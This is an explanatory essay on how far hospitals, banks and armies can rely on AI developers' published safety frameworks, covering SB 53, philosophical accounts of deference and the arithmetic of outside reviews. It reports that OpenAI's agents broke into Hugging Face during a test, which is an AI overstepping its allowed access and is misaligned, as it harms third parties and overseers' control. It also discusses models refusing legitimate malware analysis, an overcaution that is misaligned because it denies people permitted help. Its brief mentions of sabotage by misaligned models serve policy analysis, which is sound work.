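# How far an operator can rely on an AI developer's published safety framework in high-stakes deployment

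## What does an operator rely on when it relies on a developer's safety framework?

In a safety framework, a company that trains advanced AI models (the developer) states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The operator is the organization that uses the model, such as a hospital, bank, ministry or army, and it is responsible for the results. Few operators could test a model as thoroughly as its developer can, so much of what they believe about its safety comes from the developer's own publications. Legislators make the same distinction. MultiState (2025), which tracks US state legislation, pointed out that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) differs from other AI bills in placing duties on developers instead of on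 "deployers", the businesses that use the tools.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one, which Anthropic published that September (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and to take measures against them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to the 2025 edition. Frameworks began as a voluntary custom, but they became a legal duty for the largest developers in California on January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster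 (2025).

### The four documents an operator meets

An operator looking for a developer's safety rules will find four kinds of document, which are easy to confuse.

A safety framework governs the developer's conduct across its advanced models. The developer writes it for a broad audience, including regulators, researchers, rival companies and its own staff. It typically pairs a threshold with a safeguard that applies once a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity, and in September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached it. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, even while the model is still in development.

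Whether a framework legally binds its developer depends on the developer's size and jurisdiction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes its own framework as "voluntary" and as a "living document". California's SB 53 adds a legal duty. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the money. This provision gives no claim to a hospital harmed by relying on the framework, though the act preserves any rights the hospital has under other law.

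The act also leaves the content of the rules largely to the developer. It lists ten topics that a framework must describe, including thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. A developer can change its rules as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The framework that California enforces may also not be the developer's best-known one. Anthropic, for example, notes that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. An operator that relies on the legal duty should therefore check which document it has read.

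A system card is a developer's report on one model, written for people who will use or study it, and it covers the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added. Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model, giving its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. It records findings and contains few commitments about the future, but the developer is accountable for its accuracy because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

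A usage policy, by contrast, binds the customer. The developer writes it to set out what the customer may and may not do with the model, and it binds the customer through the contract they accept. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns partly through its Usage Policy. An operator whose concern is missing from the framework may therefore find it in the Usage Policy, but as a rule the operator must follow rather than a commitment by Anthropic.

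The contract is the only one of the four that both sides have to accept, and normally the only one that gives the operator a right it can enforce. If its terms leave out the safety framework, the developer can ordinarily change the framework without breaking the contract. Anthropic has a designated officer who reviews major contracts for consistency with its policy, but that review does not make the policy's promises part of the customer's terms.

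Developers also publish guides, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how they want their models to behave, which an operator could easily mistake for how the models do behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

Older laws can also apply to a developer's safety statements. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The grounds include public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that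 Bonta calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the court accepts the deception argument, published safety promises will carry more legal weight than SB 53 alone gives them. But the plaintiff is again the state, so an operator with losses would still have to bring its own case.

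### Reliance, trust and contractual assurance

An operator relies on a framework when it arranges its work so that things go badly if the framework fails. A bank does this when it skips a test because the system card reports that the developer has already run it. Reliance depends on what the operator does, whatever it thinks of the developer, so a bank with only one possible supplier may rely on a developer it considers careless.

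An operator that trusts a developer expects it to keep its word because of its record, interests or character, even if nobody could force it to. Contractual assurance is a promise with a remedy, and it works even between parties that do not trust each other. But the remedy comes after the failure, and damages do not undo a fatal dose, so a contract is better at shifting the cost of a failure than at preventing one.

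If the contract leaves out the framework, the operator can rely only on trust in the developer and whatever pressure the state applies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The earlier version had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic said it dropped this commitment because if one careful company pauses and the others do not, the least careful set the pace. That may well be a good reason, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the earlier version.

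### The five conditions

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to check prescriptions, and its safety committee cites the developer's framework as a reason to go ahead. That reason is sound only if five conditions all hold.

*Coverage* means that the framework addresses the harm the operator fears. The hospital fears a wrong dose for one patient, but frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

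*Adequacy* means that the rule, if the developer follows it, prevents the harm. A nurse who gives exactly the dose on the label can still harm the patient if the label is wrong. Outsiders struggle to judge adequacy from the published text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks do not explicitly link a capability to its likely real-world effect, so readers have to use the developer's planned response, such as delaying a release, to infer how much risk it will accept.

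Even a good rule helps only if the developer follows it, which is the condition of *compliance*. A developer can sign off on a check that nobody carried out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) treats compliance and adequacy as matters for separate reviews. It also describes an information gap between the people who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including customers, governments and the company's own board.

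*Transfer* means that the developer's test results also hold in the operator's setting. They may not hold when a hospital connects the model to its own patient records and gives it its own instructions, because the developer has tested neither. Sometimes the whole setting differs. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, to apply first inside AI companies and to reach government and other high-stakes settings only "down the line". A ministry that reads Anthropic's assessment of this danger may therefore be reading mainly about the risk within Anthropic.

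*Continuity* means that the rule and the model stay the same for as long as the operator relies on them. If the manufacturer replaces a lift's control software overnight, last month's inspection no longer applies to that lift. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026; the first was a complete rewrite and most of the others made smaller changes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Operators get little warning of such changes, since Anthropic undertakes to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and SB 53 lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A hospital that needs six months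 to approve a new tool could finish under a different policy from the one its committee read. METR's *Published company policies* indexes Anthropic's versions back to 2023, so the hospital can still find the old text.

All five conditions have to hold at once, so the operator must multiply together its confidence in each. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure of each condition and the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds wouldn't change its confidence in the others. The probability that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure that all five hold, the hospital would need to be almost 98% sure of each one.

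The conditions are not independent, and the figure depends on how they are correlated. The chance that all five hold would be 90% if the failures always occurred together, and 50% if no two ever did, because the five 10% chances of failure would then add up. Independence gives a value between these limits. A careful developer is more likely both to write good rules and to follow them, which makes the true figure higher than independence implies. But a strict rule is harder to keep than a lax one, and a developer that repairs an inadequate rule breaks continuity, which both lower the figure. The first effect is probably stronger, though that is a guess.

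Coverage differs from the other conditions because an operator can mostly settle it by reading the framework. If the framework plainly addresses the harm, four uncertain conditions remain and the figure rises to about 66%. The figure is zero if the framework plainly omits the harm, however conscientious the developer is. The 41% left over from the first calculation is the chance that the framework fails to support the committee's decision. It is not the chance of an accident, because the model may behave well anyway or a pharmacist may catch the error.

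### Deference in both directions

Deference means acting on another party's judgement instead of one's own. The hospital defers to the developer on how the model behaves, because the developer trained it and has tested it at length. The operator usually knows more than the developer about how people will use the model. A hospital knows who reads the output and who signs the prescription, and an army knows its missions, its orders and its lawyers' advice. The operator may therefore ask the developer to defer in turn and leave decisions about use to the operator's own procedures and personnel. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose over such a request.

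The usage policy and the contract determine who decides how a model may be used. A developer that enforces a usage policy keeps part of that decision, but gives it up if it signs a contract permitting every lawful use. California's SB 53 leaves room for such contracts when the customer is the federal government. The act does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

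The developer can also have difficulty seeing what the operator does. It may be able to observe some of the operator's use while the model runs on servers that it or its cloud partner controls, but it may see nothing once the model runs on the operator's own systems. It then has to ask the operator the hospital's questions: whether the operator's rules address the misuse the developer fears, whether they would prevent it, whether personnel follow them, whether what worked in exercises works in the field, and whether the rules will remain in force after a change of command.

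## When is it reasonable to defer to another party's safety judgement?

A hospital that defers to a developer accepts a judgement it cannot fully check, as does a developer that defers to an army. Most people do the same when they believe a doctor, a car mechanic or an astronomer. Philosophers have asked when it is rational to believe an expert in this way, and what people should do with their own opinion once they have heard the expert's.

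### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody could always follow "think for oneself", one of Kant's basic rules for avoiding error. He imagines a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that this person can still rationally believe the claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has done the research. Those reasons are evidence about the expert, though, and add nothing to the case for the claim itself, which is only as strong as the expert's research.

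Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. A developer's safety staff are presumably in a similar position, so an operator that insisted on checking everything itself would be asking for more first-hand knowledge than most of the developer's own employees have.

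When people rely on each other's word, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. A hospital may trust its software supplier, which trusts a cloud company, which trusts the developer's system card. If only the developer has tested the model, the hospital has no more evidence of its safety than those tests provide, even though three companies vouch for it.

Hardwig argues that a layperson who accepts someone as the expert cannot rationally refuse to defer. The layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are sound. He allows exceptions, for instance when the expert has a stake in the answer, lies, covers for colleagues or gives in to pressure from others in the field. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. A developer earns money from the model it is judging, so it has a stake in the answer,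 and Hardwig's exception applies to an operator deciding whether to defer to it.

Hardwig's argument also applies only to claims that someone can investigate, and it supports deferring to the person who has investigated them at length. The claim that a model can find security flaws is of this kind. A developer's claim that it followed its own rule last month is different, because the developer is a witness to its own conduct and its technical skill hardly matters. Whether it will keep the rule next year depends on its intentions. The argument therefore gives an operator a fairly good reason to defer on test results, a weaker one on past compliance and almost none on future compliance.

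### What evidence can an operator get about a developer?

Hardwig doubts that a layperson can spot any but the more obvious frauds. Alvin Goldman is a little more hopeful. His *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who contradict each other. An operator often has only one expert to judge, the developer, which makes some of this evidence harder to get.

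A novice can rarely judge experts' technical claims, but may notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other cannot. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. A system card includes no opposing expert, so an operator has to find objections elsewhere, for example by sending outside researchers' criticisms to the developer and asking for written answers. The operator can also check things that require no special training, such as whether the developer tested the model version it is selling.

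*Agreement from other experts.* Numbers can mislead, because a guru's followers all agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong. Goldman states the condition exactly. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A second party's agreement with a safety judgement adds evidence only if that party is more likely to agree when the judgement is right than when it is wrong. If a hundred hospitals adopt a model because they have all read the same system card, the next hospital learns nothing from the hundredth adoption that it could not learn from the card. It would learn something more if some of those hospitals had run their own trials and would have rejected the model after a bad result.

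*Appraisals by third parties* include credentials and ratings. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, so they raise the same worry about independence. For a developer, the appraisers are the outside bodies that test its models or review its compliance.

Evidence of interests and biases is often the easiest to get. For example, a developer's financial interest in releasing models is obvious. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to see. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its findings to win funding. If developers and their outside testers all overrate the same kind of test, an operator will not detect the error by comparing their judgements.

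Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, an operator cannot tell in advance whether a safeguard will hold, but it can find out later whether attackers got through.

Track records are less useful for judging rare events. Ten releases without a breach don't show that a developer reliably follows its rules. A developer that broke them on 26% of releases would still have a 5% chance of a clean run of ten, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes that every breach is discovered. A developer can build a record faster on small, frequent and visible promises, such as publishing reports on time, but it may keep those promises and still be careless with tests.

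### What a published statement and an outside review are worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each kind of evidence should change an operator's confidence that a developer complies with its safety framework. The change depends on how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the developer complied than if it did not.

Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a developer follows its safety framework, and the developer then publishes a statement that it does. If compliant and non-compliant developers would all publish the same statement, the operator should remain 80% sure. The statement's length and detail make no difference unless a non-compliant developer would have found the detail harder to produce.

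An outside review can do better. Let *p* be the operator's confidence beforehand, *d* the share of non-compliant developers that the review catches, and *f* the share of compliant developers that it wrongly flags. After a clean review,

P(complies | clean review) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

If *p* is 80%, and a review catches 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant firms, a clean review should raise the operator's confidence that the firm is compliant to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or about 90%. If the review flags a problem, that confidence should fall to 25%. A flag changes the operator's confidence much more than a clean result does, because the review misses many breaches but rarely flags a compliant firm.

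The value of a clean result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Share of breaches the review catches | Confidence after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 0% | 79% |

The review becomes worthless when the catch rate falls to 5%, because the reviewer then flags compliant and non-compliant firms equally often. If the catch rate falls to zero, a clean result counts slightly against the developer, because the reviewer flags only compliant firms. If the false alarm rate also fell to zero, every firm would pass, and the operator's confidence that the developer is compliant would stay at 80%, as it did after the developer's own statement.

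An operator will rarely know what share of breaches a reviewer catches. If it thinks 60% and zero are equally likely, it should use the average, 30%, and be no more than 84% confident that a condition is met. An operator that starts at 80% confidence would need a reviewer that catches about 92% of breaches to reach the roughly 98% that the hospital needed on each of its five conditions.

A second clean review of the same quality would raise the operator's confidence from 90% to about 96%, provided the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer only read the first one's report and agreed, the figure would stay at 90%, for the reason Goldman gives. If both reviewers worked from documents the developer chose, it would fall between the two. The calculation also does not account for breaches that the prospect of inspection may deter.

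### Should the expert's view replace one's own?

An operator with good evidence that the developer is the better judge must still decide what to do with its own opinion. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out his answer. People should follow an authority if its directives would lead them to act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than trying to follow those reasons directly would. It must also be more important to act well on the matter than to decide for oneself.

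Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board presumably knows best how to run a marina, and few members mind leaving such a decision to it. The rule then replaces the members' own reasons for and against water toys, because the board has in theory already weighed those reasons.

Raz also thinks an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that apply to the people who must follow them. A safety framework meets this standard only in part, because the developer sets its thresholds with mass casualties in mind, while the hospital's main reason for caution is each patient's safety. Raz's second requirement can also fail, because a doctor who signs a prescription has a professional duty to judge it herself, even if the developer's judgement is better than hers.

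Placani doubts that people can reliably tell whether an authority passes Raz's test. For example, they may be unable to weigh better results against the value of deciding for themselves. She also argues that evidence of better results may justify only acting *as if* the authority were legitimate. That is probably enough for an operator, which needs to decide what to do more than it needs to believe the authority is legitimate, but the operator should record the assumption so that someone revisits it.

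Raz's and Hardwig's arguments are also difficult to apply to operators because both compare deference with relying on one's own judgement. An operator can instead decline to use the model, or use it only where mistakes would do little harm. A hospital that would test a model badly has a reason to prefer the developer's tests to its own, but this does not by itself give it a reason to involve the model in prescribing.

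In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's idea from action to belief. If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

An operator can make fewer mistakes by deferring to a developer whose judgement is more accurate. Suppose the developer is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of some type, the operator is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the developer will be right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. An operator that always follows the developer will be right 90% of the time, while one that follows its own judgement in a random half of the disagreements will be right 80% of the time.

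Jennifer Lackey, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), objects that people who set aside all their own reasons in deference to an authority cannot recognise an outrageous claim, which leaves them defenceless if the authority is corrupt or badly wrong. She would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh alongside other evidence.

The same arithmetic supports her when the operator's own evidence is unusually strong. Suppose a hospital pharmacist sees the model approve ten times the normal dose of a common drug. The hospital might be right 99% of the time on a point this plain. If the developer is right 90% of the time, the hospital will be right in about 92% of their disagreements. Zagzebski's defenders can answer that an absurd claim is a reason to stop regarding its source as an authority. But the hospital can only see that the claim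 is absurd by using its own knowledge of doses, which it was supposed to have set aside.

Lackey's advice suits operators better. An operator that weighs the evidence properly will side with the developer in ordinary disagreements anyway, and it can still object in clear cases. But people may overrate their own certainty and treat every disagreement as a clear case. A hospital can limit this risk by deciding beforehand which observations will override the developer's assurance, such as any approved dose above the maximum in its own drug guide.

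### An expert with a commercial interest

A financial interest can affect the conclusions that research reaches. Goldman reports a 1999 study which found that research on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofit organisations funded it, but only 5% of the time when drug companies did. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

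Whatever the cause, good news from a source that nearly always gives good news carries little information. If 95% of company-funded studies avoid an unfavourable conclusion, one more such result can raise a reader's confidence that a drug is worthwhile by a factor of at most 1/0.95, for example from 50% to 53%. The same result from a nonprofit study, which occurs 62% of the time, could in principle raise that confidence from 50% to 81%. An operator can apply this to system cards by asking how often the developer has concluded that a model was not ready for release.

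A developer's statements deserve more weight when they go against its own interest. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level is a partial example, because it obliged the company to pay for stronger safeguards but also advertised a very capable model.

A developer can also mislead without lying by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose it commissions two independent reviews of the kind described above and shows the operator only a clean one. A non-compliant developer has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result from two attempts, so the operator's confidence should rise to 86%, rather than the 90% that a clean result would justify if there had been only one review. With five attempts, the operator's confidence should rise only to 81%, barely above where it started. The operator should ask how many reviews took place and who decided which ones to publish.

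A developer's commercial interest can also work in the operator's favour, because a developer that wants to keep its customers has a strong reason to find the faults they would notice. It has less reason to find faults that would stay hidden or that would hurt people who are not its customers. An operator therefore has better grounds to believe a developer about how often a model crashes than about whether an internal safety check took place.

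### An expert in the technology who does not know the domain

*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), a blog post on a later defence of replacing one's own reasons with an expert's, argues that one person may have better evidence while another reasons better about the domain, so that neither ranks above the other. This challenges the suggestion, in talk of deferring to "the expert", that one party simply knows more. The post also raises the concern that talk of epistemic authorities encourages people to turn such partial comparisons into a general ranking by intelligence, although it grants that the view does not logically require this.

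Operators and developers are usually in this mixed position. Suppose a hospital's doctors write 5,000 faulty prescriptions a year and its pharmacists catch 90% of them, so 500 reach patients. The developer offers a model that catches 85% of the faults, and staff correct every fault it flags, which leaves 750 for the pharmacists to check. If they still caught 90%, only 75 would reach patients. But if they relax because a machine has already checked, and catch only 20%, 600 would reach patients, 100 more than before, even though the developer's figure was accurate.

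The developer was the right party to ask how many faults the model catches, at least if its test cases resembled the hospital's. But the developer had no special knowledge of how pharmacists behave at the end of a night shift. In this example, the hospital would do better without the model unless the pharmacists catch at least a third of the faults it misses, and only the hospital can find out whether they do.

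An operator should split a question such as "is this model safe for us?" into parts and defer to the developer on the parts it has studied. The same applies when an army asks a developer to defer to it. Military lawyers know the law of armed conflict far better than an AI company does, but that knowledge does not cover how often a model misreads a photograph.

### When to defer

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. Trusting an untrustworthy party does harm, and refusing to trust a reliable one wastes what it has to offer. Placing trust well requires evidence of whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable. She added that people can earn trust by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it takes back socks with no questions asked.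 A developer could do something similar by letting a hospital leave its contract without penalty if the developer breaks or weakens its framework.

How much evidence an operator needs depends on the stakes. Let *g* be what the operator gains if the developer's judgement is sound and *l* what it loses if the judgement is wrong, both compared with not using the model. Relying on the judgement is better on average than not using the model only if the operator's confidence in it is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the operator needs to be 90% sure. The clean review from the earlier example is just enough to reach that level if compliance is the operator's only doubt. If the loss would be nineteen times the gain, the operator needs to be 95% sure, and one such review isn't enough. The operator can also reduce the confidence it needs by limiting the damage. If a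 second check by a pharmacist cuts the loss from nine times the gain to three times, the operator needs to be only 75% sure, so its original 80% is enough without any review.

Deference on a particular question is reasonable if the operator can meet these requirements:

1. It can name the inquiry behind the judgement, including who carried it out, when, and on which version of the model, and it could not do better itself.
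2. The question lies within the developer's expertise. The operator answers the parts that depend on its own staff, patients, customers or missions.
3. The evidence would probably have been different if the judgement were wrong. If the developer would have published the same words either way, they count for nothing.
4. Where the developer has an interest in the answer, at least some of the evidence comes from a source that the developer does not control, and the operator has a rough idea of how many problems that source would miss.
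5. Its confidence is above the level that the stakes require, after allowing for whatever it has done to limit the damage.
6. It has decided in advance what would make it stop deferring, and it is able to stop.

An operator that fails the third or fourth requirement may still use the model, but it should plan as though the developer had given no assurance on that point. If an army asks a developer to defer to its judgement, the developer can use the same list with the roles reversed. The fourth requirement will probably be the hardest to meet, since the army may classify the evidence and control who sees it.

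## What do the published frameworks promise, and what do they leave out?

An operator has reason to defer to a developer only on harms that the developer has examined. The frameworks in force in late 2026 cover a short list of catastrophes, which varies by company.

### Which harms do the frameworks cover?

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Another threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global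 catastrophe more likely. The last covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It commits itself only to the plans, so an operator can't treat the recommendations as Anthropic's rules. The two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of the model, but it recommends that developers make their safeguards strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers from reliably getting past them.

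OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

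A bank worried about AI-assisted hacking will find a threshold for it in OpenAI's framework but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic may still discuss hacking in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
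| Promised response | Planned safeguards for each threshold; a duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee |
| How the text changes | The same two officers propose changes and the board approves them | The advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides |

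Other developers' frameworks are similar to these. METR found common elements such as conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy, though each company manages risk in its own way. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. All three companies wrote mainly about large-scale harm, so an operator worried about individual errors would gain little by switching between them.

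### Wrong answers

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A wrong dose for one patient is plausible, measurable, and possibly irreversible, but it is far too small to count as severe, and it isn't novel, because hospitals made dosing errors long before they had AI.

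A danger can meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and still fail the test of novelty. Suppose 5,000 hospitals use the same model and its errors cause one extra death a year in each. The total of 5,000 deaths a year would count as severe harm, but the danger would not count as novel. It would also be hard to notice, since each hospital would see only one of those deaths.

Anthropic's policy similarly focuses on "catastrophic risk", its term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems. It sets no standard for the accuracy of medical answers, credit decisions or military targeting. Its sabotage threshold is the most relevant to an army, but it covers only models that could undermine the people relying on them in ways that lead towards a global catastrophe. It doesn't cover a model that mistakes a school for a barracks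 because the photograph is blurred.

OpenAI has also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* recounts the company's explanation that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harms. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but he does not think this excuses OpenAI. The framework's first version had set the Critical level for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. An election authority that had chosen OpenAI partly because of that rule would have lost it when the new version came out.

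Most of the evidence about ordinary errors is in the system cards. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on health questions, mental health and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These results can help a hospital choose a model. But the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for them, so OpenAI would not have to delay a release because of a poor score on health questions.

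### Refusing a legitimate task

The frameworks set thresholds for the danger that a model will help someone cause harm, but not for the danger that it will fail to help someone with a legitimate need. For example, if criminals encrypt a hospital's records overnight, the only technician on duty might ask a model to help analyse the malware. The model may refuse because the request looks much like one from an attacker.

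Stronger safeguards can make such refusals more common. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it tightened the default restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research into security flaws and said the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that a separate version for everyday conversation refused legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts.

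Anthropic's planned safeguards against weapons misuse include filter exemptions for trusted users. A laboratory with a legitimate need can ask for an exemption, and should do so well before it needs one. A hospital should test the model in advance with the requests it is likely to make in an emergency, and it also needs a procedure that works without the model.

### Where do developers keep discretion?

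OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides how much is sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same phrase to describe the safeguards on three models the company released in July. An operator can't tell from this phrase how much risk remains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

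OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the situation is real, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, but the competitor's safeguards could be very weak, and OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

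Anthropic keeps the discretion to change the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. It commits either to follow those descriptions or to track and report notable departures, generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic could therefore change a safeguard without breaking its policy, and a hospital relying on that safeguard might not learn of the change for months.

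Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case relies heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that other developers already impose, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The officer also uses their judgement to interpret the policy.

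The right to revise gives a developer the most discretion, because the developer can change a rule shortly before it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to the harms in question. That argument may be correct, but an operator that read the old standard in April would have expected more protection than it got.

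A framework's definitions matter as much as its rules. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if, among other things, AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. If better hardware and methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), which is two normal years of progress in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI begins to speed up its own improvement. But the clarification makes the threshold harder to reach than some readers would have assumed, and several of Anthropic's firmest commitments apply only above it.

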